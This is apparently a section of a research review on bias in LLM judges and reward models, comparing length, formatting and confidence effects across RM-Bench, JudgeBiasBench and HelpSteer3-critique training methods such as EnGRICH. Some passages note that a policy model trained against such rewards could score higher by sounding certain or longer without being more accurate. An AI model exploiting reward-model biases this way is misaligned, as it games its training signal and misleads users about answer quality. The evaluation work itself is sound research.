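In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges without training them further. These models can either reason in writing before giving a verdict or answer immediately. The prompt was the same in both modes, so the comparison isolates the effect of writing first.

On the original Chat Hard pairs, reasoning raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model from 60.1% to 78.8%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.6% to 60.1%, but the 0.6-billion-parameter model improved only from 44.5% to 46.6%. Apparently, a model has to be capable enough to write useful reasoning. Without reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 70.3% when the prompt included a reference answer from a stronger model and 68.9% with a scoring rubric, each about half the gain from reasoning.

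The researchers then tested the 4-billion-parameter model for six biases on a sample of RewardBench pairs. To test for verbosity bias, they had a language model lengthen the rejected answer, and they drew only on pairs with verifiable answers. The verbosity average therefore covers only the Chat Hard and reasoning categories, while the other averages cover all four.

| Change to the pair or prompt | Average, reasoning off | Average, reasoning on | Chat Hard, off | Chat Hard, on |
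|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 83.4 | 91.3 | 72.8 | 80.0 |
| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.5 | 91.8 | 79.2 | 84.4 |
| Naming a source, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2 | 93.2 | 85.7 | 83.7 |
| Attributing an answer to a demographic group | 87.8 | 93.2 | 79.3 | 87.9 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 89.2 | 93.8 | 84.1 | 89.1 |
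| Lengthening the rejected answer | 73.9 | 83.5 | 59.5 | 71.9 |

Verbosity was the most damaging of the six biases, whether or not the judge reasoned first, and reasoning improved the average score by almost 10 points. But on Chat Hard, naming a source affected the judge slightly more when it reasoned first. None of the tests varied formatting or how confident an answer sounded, which JudgeBiasBench does cover.

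The higher verbosity score is weaker evidence of less length bias than it seems. Jayarao and colleagues call the scores both consistency and accuracy. If they are accuracies, the results on Chat Hard suggest that reasoning helped less when the rejected answer was longer. Reasoning raised the log-odds of a correct verdict by 0.90 on the original pairs and by 0.56 on the lengthened ones. The reasoning judge scored about 7 points lower on the lengthened pairs than on the original ones, while the immediate judge scored less than 1 point lower. This comparison is rough because the two sets of pairs are not the same. In the reasoning category, the immediate judge scored higher on the lengthened pairs than on the original ones, 88.3 against 77.1, which suggests a difference in the pairs or the measure.

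If the scores instead give the share of verdicts that stayed the same, they have the same weakness as the accuracy gap, because a judge that gets better at assessing quality will score higher even if it gives length the same weight. Either way, the judge may have improved mainly by finding more errors. This would fit with Soumik's experiment, in which four of five judges preferred padded text more strongly after a step-by-step analysis. Padding adds no errors to find, whereas the rejected answers in the Qwen3 test were already worse before anyone lengthened them.

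The results also provide little evidence about the effects of training on rationales, because Qwen3's developers had already trained it to reason. Turning that reasoning off does not produce a model that learned from preference labels alone.

### Hard accuracy of reasoning reward models

Newer reward models that reason at length before giving a verdict do well on RM-Bench. The table compares some of the models from *RM-R1* (2025) with three scalar models included in the same paper. The last column is half the difference between the log-odds of easy and hard accuracy, a rough measure of how much weight a model gives to style.

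| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Weight on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.11 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 78.0% | 69.2% | 54.9% | 0.53 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (scalar) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.60 |
| RM-R1, Qwen-Instruct 7B | 79.2% | 71.7% | 59.7% | 0.47 |
| RM-R1, Qwen-Instruct 32B | 86.3% | 80.5% | 70.4% | 0.49 |
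| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled 7B | 75.9% | 73.1% | 68.1% | 0.19 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled 32B | 89.5% | 85.4% | 76.7% | 0.48 |

The smallest Qwen-based RM-R1 model is 3 points less accurate than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model when both answers have the same style, but 13 points more accurate on hard comparisons. Better error detection cannot explain that difference, so the RM-R1 model must rely less on style. Larger RM-R1 models got more hard comparisons right mainly because they judged quality better, not because they relied even less on style. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the Qwen-based models' accuracy on hard comparisons by almost 11 points, while the weight they put on style stayed about the same. In the DeepSeek-distilled models, both hard accuracy and the weight on style rose with size.

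The larger Skywork model has a weight close to 0.5 without producing any text, so writing out the reasoning isn't the only way to get a weight that low. The scalar models also differ from RM-R1 in base model and training data, and the comparison includes no label-only model trained from the same base on the same preference pairs. RM-R1's lower weight may therefore not come from reasoning or rationale supervision.

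In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) trained scalar and generative reward models on the same data, about 30,000 preference pairs divided into four groups by length. They tested the models on long answers instead of RM-Bench. The length of the training texts hardly affected the scalar models' accuracy, while the generative models tended to do better after training on longer texts. The experiment did not measure whether either kind of model favored the longer of two answers.

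In a separate test, Huang and colleagues made pairs of answers, 1,000 to 8,000 tokens long, that were identical except that one contained false statements or harmful content and the other contained an accurate or harmless counterpart. As a judge, GPT-4o detected fewer of the problems as the answers grew longer, especially problems in the middle. A scalar Skywork model was less affected by length. The two answers in each pair were about equally long, so the test did not measure length bias. But a generative judge that misses errors in long texts could choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one even if it had no preference for length.

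## Eighteen judges compared under rewritten length, formatting and confidence

JudgeBiasBench tests generative and scalar models on the same rewritten answers. It also covers confident tone, which the experiments with Con-J, direct preference optimization and written critiques all left out. When the rewrite changed length, Auto-J and Prometheus, two generative judges trained on written feedback, reversed 73.8% and 51.2% of their correct verdicts, while the seven scalar reward models reversed between 12.5% and 38.2% of theirs. Rationales may not be the cause of this gap, because the judges differ in many other ways. Zhou and colleagues publish enough detail to check some of the other explanations.

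### The rewritten pairs

The researchers drew 500 pairs of answers for each of twelve biases from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large set of comparisons labeled by people. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the answers so that style favored the worse one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether the better answer was still better. After this check, 291 pairs remained for length, 304 for formatting (which the paper calls beauty bias) and 351 for confidence (assertiveness bias).

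In one of the paper's examples of a confident rewrite, a user asks for 2 plus 2, "but spooky". The better answer gives 4 in a spooky voice, and the worse one says the sum is "undoubtedly" 666.

Two PhD students checked 16 of the remaining pairs for each of these three biases. The originally better answer was still better in all 16 length pairs, 15 confidence pairs and 14 formatting pairs. A few of the reversed verdicts on formatting may therefore be correct, because restructuring an answer can make it more useful.

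### Judges trained on written feedback

The table covers twelve of the eighteen judges. It gives each judge's bias sensitivity rate, which is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewrite. The last column is accuracy on the original pairs, averaged over all the biases that apply to the judge.

| Judge | Kind | Length | Formatting | Confidence | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
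| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | prompted | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 83.9% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | prompted | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 80.4% |
| o4-mini | prompted | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 83.8% |
| Auto-J-13B | trained on written feedback | 73.8% | 61.9% | 45.5% | 65.6% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | trained on written feedback | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 66.1% |
| JudgeLM-7B | trained on written feedback | 59.1% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 53.4% |
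| Selene-1-Mini (Llama-3.1-8B) | trained on written feedback | 23.9% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 75.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 83.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | scalar | 22.2% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | scalar | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | scalar | 31.8% | 38.4% | 20.6% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | scalar | 30.8% | 40.4% | 18.6% | 80.3% |

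Of the two scalar models not shown, the one based on Qwen3 has the lowest length rate, 12.5%. The one based on Llama 3 has the highest formatting and confidence rates of any scalar model, 50.2% and 28.1%.

The judges trained on written feedback learned from different sources. Auto-J was trained to imitate judgments that GPT-4 wrote using separate criteria for each of 58 kinds of task. *Prometheus 2* (2024) describes a judge made by training Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to imitate feedback from two datasets. People checked the feedback in one of these datasets and judged 99.5% of it coherent, so incoherent reasons probably don't explain Prometheus's high rates.

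*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) trained a judge on 100,000 comparisons with scores and reasons from GPT-4. The judge gives its scores before its reasons, so the reasons it writes cannot influence its verdict, although learning to write them may have. Auto-J and JudgeLM could both have learned any bias GPT-4 had from its verdicts as easily as from its reasons, so their high rates don't show that the reasons caused them.

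Zhou and colleagues also conclude that strong reasoning ability protects generative judges, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. The evidence is mixed for length and style, because Kimi-K2-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, had lower rates than both DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini on length, formatting and confidence.

### Selene and the scalar models that share its base

Auto-J, Prometheus and JudgeLM start from older base models than most of the scalar models. Selene-1-Mini is a closer comparison because it derives from Llama-3.1-8B, as do five of the scalar models. Its length rate of 23.9% is within those five models' range of 15.5% to 38.2%, and its formatting rate of 47.9% is just above their range of 20.4% to 46.8%. Its confidence rate of 43.8% is about twice the top of their range, 6.3% to 21.6%.

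Selene did learn from written reasons. According to *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), Selene's developers took 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets and had a language model write two critiques for each, one arguing for the correct judgment and one for an incorrect judgment, much as Con-J does with its hints. Training made the first critique and its judgment more likely and the second less likely. In 30% of the training pairs, the developers kept only the judgments. They did not train a version of Selene on judgments alone for comparison.

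The developers also removed chosen critiques that did not fit their judgments. In the finished model, critique and judgment disagreed in only about 0.1% of 3,000 test cases. If that also holds on JudgeBiasBench, a confident tone that changes Selene's verdict usually changes its critique too. Con-J's rationales often took no side, so a bias could affect the verdict directly.

The best available control for Selene may be Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model it was trained from. Zhou and colleagues also tested that model as a prompted judge and averaged its results over all twelve biases.

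| | Accuracy before rewriting | Accuracy after rewriting | Loss | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 71.2% | 56.9% | 14.3 points | 31.6% |
| Selene-1-Mini | 75.2% | 60.8% | 14.4 points | 23.9% |

Selene's training made its verdicts more accurate and lowered the bias sensitivity rate by almost 8 points, but the rewrites still reduced accuracy by the same amount as before training. They changed the untrained model's verdicts from right to wrong on about 22% of all pairs and from wrong to right on 8%, compared with 18% and 4% for Selene.

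Selene's developers reached a more favorable conclusion using EvalBiasBench, where Selene's accuracy was 86.3% and the untrained model's was 65.0%. That benchmark has only 80 hand-written examples, so the difference is 17 examples. It also gives only one accuracy figure per judge, so a judge that got better at recognizing errors would score higher even if its bias stayed the same.

Differences in training data could also explain much of the gap between Selene and the best scalar model. The table's two Skywork models are both label-only scalar models based on Llama-3.1-8B, but the newer one was trained on a larger and more carefully curated set of preferences. Its rate is 26 points lower on formatting and 15 points lower on confidence. These differences are about as large as many of those between generative and scalar models.

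### How much weaker judgment and chance explain

A judge that assigns lower probability to its correct verdicts will reverse more of them under the same amount of bias. Suppose a rewrite lowers the log-odds of a correct verdict by 1 for two judges and changes nothing else. A judge that starts at 84% accuracy falls to 66% and loses 22% of its correct verdicts, while one that starts at 70% falls to 46% and loses 34%. Auto-J and Prometheus started with much lower accuracy than the scalar models, so part of their high reversal rates comes from weaker judgment.

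A rough correction is to calculate the fall in log-odds for each judge:

$$d = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{a(1-b)}{1-a(1-b)}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy on the original pairs for a given bias, and $b$ is the bias sensitivity rate. The second term uses the share of pairs the judge got right both before and after the rewrite. A larger $d$ means the bias pulls the judge more strongly toward the wrong answer.

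| | Length | Formatting | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 2.45 | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| Prometheus | 1.52 | 1.50 | 1.95 |
| Selene | 0.84 | 1.66 | 1.59 |
| Range of the seven scalar models | 0.68–1.61 | 0.89–1.77 | 0.39–1.09 |

After this correction, only one of the three judges trained on written feedback, Auto-J, is outside the scalar models' range on length, and none is outside it on formatting. On confidence, all three are above every scalar model. The clearest sign of bias in these judges is therefore their response to a confident tone, even though the largest raw figure is Auto-J's rate for length.

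The correction leaves out wrong verdicts that became right, because the paper reports their number only for all biases combined. These changes were somewhat more common in the scalar models than in Auto-J or Selene, so including them would probably widen the gap a little.

Those pooled counts also show how much of each rate could be random. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, a net loss of 93 out of 4,504, so many of its changes may have little to do with bias. Auto-J changed 1,149 correct verdicts to wrong ones and only 201 in the other direction, which lowered its accuracy by 21 points and is too large an imbalance for random changes to explain.

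JudgeLM's original accuracy is close to chance, so its results show little about whether style outweighs quality in its judgments. Some of its errors may be ties, since it can give both answers the same score. Its judgments changed for the worse in 763 cases and for the better in 279, so the changes were not purely random.

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, had the same problem with seven prompted judges. They had a larger model rewrite the worse answers to include various biases, which raised the error rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 41.7% to 52.5%. The smallest judge's error rate rose only from 48.6% to 53.1%. In two cases, a judge whose error rate on one kind of task started near 50% made slightly fewer errors on it after the rewrite. A small fall in a weak judge's accuracy is therefore not good evidence that it resists bias.

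The check by Gemini 2.5 Pro removed the pairs that misled Gemini. This probably favored the generative judges, because they may be more likely than scalar models to make the same mistakes as Gemini. The check is therefore unlikely to explain the high rates of Auto-J and Prometheus, but it may have helped prompted judges such as Claude.

A low rate for length can also hide a bias against long answers. *One Bias After Another* tested three of the same scalar models on school mathematics. The newer Llama-based Skywork model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one 75.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but 67.7% of the time when it was verbose. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, the figures were 81.2% and 56.2%. Yet the second model had the highest length rate of any scalar model on JudgeBiasBench, which suggests it favors longer answers. Its response to length apparently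 depends on the task, so one test set cannot establish whether a reward model favors long answers in general.

### Confidence and hedging

A simpler test in *One Bias After Another* shows that tone does affect scalar models, although their low confidence rates on JudgeBiasBench suggest that they are mostly unaffected by it. The researchers took short answers to questions from four collections and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of them. They think a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last.

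All five reward models tested penalized hedging. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. The table shows the three models that JudgeBiasBench also covers. Chance is 50% in the last column.

| Scalar reward model | Confidence rate on JudgeBiasBench | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one (mathematics) |
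|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 27.1 points | 26.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7.0% | 23.1 points | 47.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 20.7% | 22.6 points | 35.1% |

The model with the lowest rate on JudgeBiasBench lost the most accuracy in the hedging test. One likely reason is that the two tests use answers of different lengths. A hedge makes up much of a one-sentence answer, whereas a full answer to a HelpSteer3 prompt contains many other signs of quality. Selene's high rate compared with the scalar models therefore applies only to longer answers, and neither test shows how Selene would treat a short hedged answer.

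The reward models also penalized hedging when it would have been appropriate. On the mathematics questions that the newer Llama-based Skywork model got wrong, it still preferred the plain version of the correct answer to the hedged version every time. On general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, it did so 98.6% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it preferred the hedged one in only 2.4% of the MMLU pairs. The one clear exception was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on a set of questions with plausible wrong options.

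In another test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label received the highest reward. If a model preferred "high" for correct answers and "low" for wrong ones, its preferred labels would correlate strongly with correctness. The correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. Lamparth and colleagues cite a related 2025 finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models scored the same answer higher when it stated higher confidence. A language model trained on such rewards could score higher by sounding certain without becoming more accurate.

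Prompted generative judges can have the same problem. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five of them, all now old, on answers to factual questions, and gave them a reference answer so they could check correctness directly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct accepted 95.0% of correct GPT-4 answers when they were worded plainly, but only 47.8% when the answers expressed doubt. The drop was much smaller for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges went by correctness regardless of wording.

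That result may also help explain Selene's high confidence rate. Selene's base model is a close successor of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so Selene may have inherited some of its aversion to hedging from that base model instead of learning it from the critiques. Zhou and colleagues give only an overall rate for the base model, so their results cannot show whether it did.

The same study shows that judges that penalize hedging don't always favor confidence. Expressions of strong confidence also lowered the share of correct answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct accepted, from 95.0% to 90.1%. JudgeBiasBench cannot separate a penalty for hedging from a preference for confidence, because it makes the better answer less confident and the worse one more confident at the same time. None of these studies compares how confidence affects a reward model trained on rationales and a matched one trained only on labels.

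### Training on wrong answers that carry the bias

Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases through training, and some of these comparisons are much better controlled. They took pairs from another preference dataset and had GPT-4o write extra rejected answers that contained subtle errors and showed a chosen bias, such as a confident tone. For some other biases, they changed the context or the order of the answers instead.

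The scalar models learned to score the correct answer above both the original rejected answer and the new ones. The generative judge first learned to imitate written reasoning from GPT-4o, using 100 examples per bias. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and a penalty of 0.5 for a badly formatted judgment. The rates below are averages over all biases, twelve for the generative judge and nine for the scalar models.

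| Judge and training | Accuracy before rewriting | Accuracy after rewriting | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Same, trained without the biased answers | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Same, trained with them | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Scalar, Qwen2.5-7B, trained without the biased answers | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Same, trained with them | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
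| Scalar, Llama-3.1-8B, trained without the biased answers | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| Same, trained with them | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

Adding the biased answers to the training data lowered the rates of both kinds of judge to about the same level, so a reward model evidently does not need rationales to achieve a low rate on this benchmark. The researchers also changed the scalar models' loss function, but the data had a much larger effect. Adding the biased answers alone lowered the Qwen-based model's rate from 33.3% to 14.4%, while changing only the loss lowered it to 30.4%.

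The training may have overcorrected. All three trained judges were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate on the rewritten pairs than on the originals, while even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less accurate on them. In the added training examples, the bias always appeared in the wrong answer or worked in its favor, so a judge could have learned to treat a confident tone or heavy formatting as a sign of error. This shortcut would also work on the test pairs, because the worse answer always has more of the feature. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. The two scalar models improved on RM-Bench, by 1.5 and 2.8 points, while the generative judge lost 2.5 points compared with the version trained without the biased answers. All three became less accurate on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with checkable answers. Separate easy and hard scores on RM-Bench would show whether the judges now prefer the plainer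 answer regardless of quality.

The rows without biased answers are more favorable to generative judges than the comparison of eighteen existing models. The generative judge and the scalar model both started from Qwen2.5-7B and used the same source of preference pairs, but after the rewrites the generative judge lost 8 points of accuracy and the scalar model lost 20. This makes it less likely that the poor results of Auto-J and Prometheus are typical of generative judges. However, the generative judge and the scalar model also differed in their training methods, the scalar model's learning rate was five times as high, and their averages cover different sets of biases. Any of these differences, as well as the reasoning, could explain the generative judge's smaller loss.

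The generative judge's first training stage is the closest test of rationale supervision itself. Imitating GPT-4o's reasoning, without reinforcement learning, lowered the rate only from 26.9% in the untrained model to 26.4%, and slightly reduced accuracy on the rewritten pairs. The researchers then compared judges that had imitated reasoning from different teachers with one that had learned to give only verdicts, after all of them had gone through the same reinforcement learning.

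| What the judge imitated first | Accuracy before rewriting | Accuracy after rewriting | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 72.9% | 76.6% | 14.3% |
| Reasoning by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.1% | 76.0% | 14.1% |
| Reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 72.9% | 76.4% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning by GPT-4o | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a teacher's reasoning consistently reduces bias, but the effect is small, and Gemini's reasoning made almost no difference. Accuracy on the rewritten pairs varied by only 1.4 points across the four judges, and two of the three that imitated reasoning scored slightly below the one that imitated verdicts. The judge trained on verdicts probably also wrote less before judging, so the comparison combines the effect of learning from reasons with the effect of writing them.

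Another of their experiments suggests that differences of this size could be noise. The researchers varied the number of biased pairs for every four original pairs. The generative judge's rate was 10.8% with one biased pair, 15.1% with two, 11.1% with three and 11.9% with four. There is no obvious reason why two should be so much worse than one or three. If the jump comes from ordinary variation between training runs, that variation is larger than the 3.5-point difference between GPT-4o's reasoning and verdicts alone.

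## Training on human critiques: results from HelpSteer3 data

HelpSteer3, the dataset behind JudgeBiasBench's rewritten pairs, includes written critiques in which human annotators explain their preferences. In 2026, four research groups used these critiques to train generative reward models. The October study by Li and colleagues, which introduced EnGRICH, is the most useful of the four because it used several of the methods to train the same two base models. Training on human critiques raised RM-Bench accuracy by one or two points over training on labels alone. But the studies do not report RM-Bench results by difficulty, so most of the evidence about length and style comes from the critiques themselves and from the language models trained against these reward models.

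### Correct verdicts with unreliable critiques

A reward model that compares two answers can pick the better one without a good reason. Suppose it finds the decisive difference in half of all pairs and guesses in the other half. It will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. If the longer answer is better in 58% of the remaining pairs, always picking the longer one there raises its accuracy to 79%. Training that rewards only the verdict therefore favors this shortcut and reinforces whatever critique the model wrote along with it. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that models rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning in mathematics, where a problem has many possible answers.

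*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The human experts preferred answer B mainly because answer A exceeded the limit and never mentioned the game's name. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but its reasons were B's "Under 100 Characters" heading, emoji and clearly labeled options. It did not check either answer's length. The larger o3 model did, and also identified the missing name.

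The measured share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques depends on the reference critique. Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with the original human ones and classed the critique as flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. *R-Align* reports only 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same dataset. In that study, Gemini 3 Pro merged the annotators' comments into a single reference and then judged whether each critique agreed with it. Gemini 3 Pro's own rate was the lowest, at 5.6%, but this is hard to interpret because it wrote the references and did the judging. All of these rates may be too high, because a valid reason that the annotators didn't mention can count as a flaw.

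### How each method uses a human critique

Li and colleagues trained two fairly small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, using 60,000 preference pairs. The 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer3 had human critiques, while the 48,000 from other datasets had only labels. Every reward model in the comparison, including the label-only one, writes a short critique before choosing A or B, so writing before judging can't by itself explain differences between them.

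The simplest method is imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce the human critique and the correct verdict. The others use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In this study, the model writes eight judgments of each pair of answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Label-only GRPO gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

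Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced RC-GRPO, in which a language model first breaks each human critique into separate points, keeping specific errors and dropping general remarks. The reward model lists its own reasons in order of importance, and another model matches each reason to at most one human point. The reward is the average precision of the list, or 0 if the verdict is wrong. Average precision is calculated by finding the share of matches in the list down to and including each matching reason, adding these shares and dividing by the number of human points.

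RM-NLHF (Wang et al.) adds its bonus $\lambda$ to the reward for a correct verdict when the F1 score for overlap with the human critique is above 0.5. For pairs without a human critique, a second model learns to predict the reward. EnGRICH's bonus is $\lambda$ times $2m/(2m+u+2e)$, where $m$ is the number of the helper model's key points that are matched, $u$ the number missed and $e$ the number misstated.

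The advertisement example shows how these rewards differ. The experts made four points: A leaves out the name, A uses hashtags, A is too long, and B fails to mention playing "in advance". Suppose a reward model picks B and gives four reasons in this order:

1. A leaves out the name.
2. B uses attractive emoji.
3. A is too long.
4. B mentions playing in advance.

The first and third reasons match, the fourth contradicts an expert, and the hashtags are missing. EnGRICH's score is $4/(4+1+2) = 0.57$. Average precision is $(1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42$. For RM-NLHF, two of the four reasons match two of the four expert points, which gives an F1 score of exactly 0.5 and no bonus.

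| Method | Reward for these four reasons | Reward for a correct verdict with reasons only about formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only GRPO | 1 | 1 |
| RC-GRPO | 0.42 | 0 |
| RM-NLHF | 1 | 1 |
| EnGRICH ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 1.29 | 1 |

Leaving out the remark about emoji would raise the critique's RC-GRPO reward to 0.50 and add the RM-NLHF bonus. It would not change the EnGRICH reward, which depends only on the points in the helper's list. EnGRICH therefore does not directly discourage style bias, since a critique can praise emoji or length without losing reward as long as it also covers the key points.

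The critique score matters most when all eight judgments reach the correct verdict. Label-only GRPO then gives them all the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the pair. Under EnGRICH, if half of the critiques score 0.8 and half score 0, the better ones get a reward 0.2 above the group's average and the worse ones 0.2 below it.

When all eight verdicts are wrong, EnGRICH shows the model one of its critiques and the points that critique missed or misstated, then asks for a revision. The prompt does not reveal the label. If the revised judgment is correct, it replaces the original, so the model has one success in the group to learn from.

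The helper first learns to write its lists of key points from the human critiques, then keeps learning during the main training. For the 48,000 pairs without critiques, a list earns a higher reward if critiques with correct verdicts score better against it than critiques with wrong ones. If the labels in those pairs favor longer answers, this step could reinforce key points that credit extra detail, even though the human critiques did not credit it.

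### Accuracy on RM-Bench

The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench. "DPO on its own judgments" is close to Con-J's method.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.88% | 65.84% |
| Imitation of human critiques | 65.14% | 66.47% |
| DPO on its own judgments | 72.05% | 69.82% |
| Label-only GRPO | 73.81% | 72.56% |
| RC-GRPO | 73.62% | 71.21% |
| RM-NLHF | 73.98% | 71.90% |
| EnGRICH | 75.12% | 74.66% |

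Label-only GRPO achieves about three quarters of EnGRICH's improvement over the untrained model. EnGRICH adds a further 1.3 points for Qwen and 2.1 for Gemma. The other two methods that reward agreement with human critiques are about as accurate as label-only GRPO on Qwen and slightly less accurate on Gemma.

Training Qwen to imitate the critiques lowered its accuracy by almost 5 points. The settings may be partly responsible, since the training made three passes over the 12,000 critiques at a learning rate 20 times that of the reinforcement learning methods. But imitation alone also barely improved Con-J or the generative judge that Zhou and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's reasoning, so training a model only to imitate good reasons evidently helps little.

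RC-GRPO was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it requires a human critique for every pair. It trained on only 12,000 pairs and received a fifth as many updates as label-only GRPO. The comparison includes no label-only model trained on the same 12,000 pairs. In their original study, Wang, Liu and colleagues did train both reward models on the same HelpSteer3 data, changing only the reward.

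| RM-Bench category | Qwen3-14B, label-only | Qwen3-14B, RC-GRPO | Qwen3-30B-A3B, label-only | Qwen3-30B-A3B, RC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 72.3% | 75.7% | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| Mathematics | 92.6% | 95.7% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| Code | 77.8% | 82.2% | 81.3% | 84.4% |
| Safety | 91.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Average | 83.6% | 86.7% | 84.9% | 87.1% |

The chat gains are the most relevant to length bias because RM-Bench's concise and detailed answers differ most in length in that category. The larger model gained 6.2 points there. But chat has only 129 prompts, and better detection of factual errors would also raise the score.

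Neither study divides its RM-Bench results into easy, normal and hard comparisons, even in the appendices of the EnGRICH paper, so the overall scores show very little about style bias. For example, a reward model that scored 83% on easy comparisons, 74% on normal ones and 64% on hard ones would average 73.7%, almost the same as the label-only Qwen3-4B model. If it stopped favoring style but judged quality equally well, it would score 74.5% on all three. Removing the bias completely would raise the average by less than a point, because losses on easy comparisons would offset most of the gain on hard ones. EnGRICH's gain of 1.3 points over label-only GRPO could therefore come with a large reduction in style bias or with none.

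The other benchmarks suggest that the improvement is mainly general. EnGRICH beat label-only GRPO on all seven benchmarks in the study, by an average of 3.3 points with Qwen and 2.9 with Gemma. The gain on RM-Bench, which is designed to test for style bias, was the smallest of the seven with Qwen and the second smallest with Gemma. If human critiques worked mainly by reducing style bias, we might expect a larger gain there, although the offsetting just described would hide part of it.

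### How much depends on the human critiques

Li and colleagues removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 whose critiques agreed poorly with the human critique (an F1 score of 0.5 or less).

| Version of EnGRICH | RM-Bench, Qwen | RM-Bench, Gemma | Unreliable critiques, Qwen | Unreliable critiques, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.12% | 74.66% | 28.1% | 17.1% |
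| No reward for the critique | 73.74% | 72.60% | 34.2% | 25.8% |
| No guided revision | 74.58% | 74.10% | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| Helper stops learning before the main training | 72.90% | 71.60% | 33.9% | 23.0% |
| Critique reward and revision only on the 12,000 pairs | 74.05% | 72.20% | 32.7% | 22.1% |

Without the reward for the critique, EnGRICH scores within 0.1 points of label-only GRPO on RM-Bench with both base models. The whole gain on that benchmark thus seems to depend on the critique reward. Each version has only one score, so differences of about a point could partly be chance, but the two base models agree closely here.

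The fourth row suggests that human critiques may not be enough by themselves. When the helper was trained only on those critiques and not updated afterward, EnGRICH scored about a point lower on RM-Bench than label-only GRPO. The helper needed further training during the main run, and for four fifths of the pairs that training used only labels. Much of the benefit therefore comes from combining human critiques with labels, so any bias in the labels can still influence which points the helper rates as important.

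In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 pairs and their labels but varied the number of human critiques, using 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000. They treated the remaining pairs as having labels only. With no critiques, the helper started from the untrained base model and learned only from labels. Accuracy and critique quality both improved as the number of critiques rose, with gains even at the smaller numbers.

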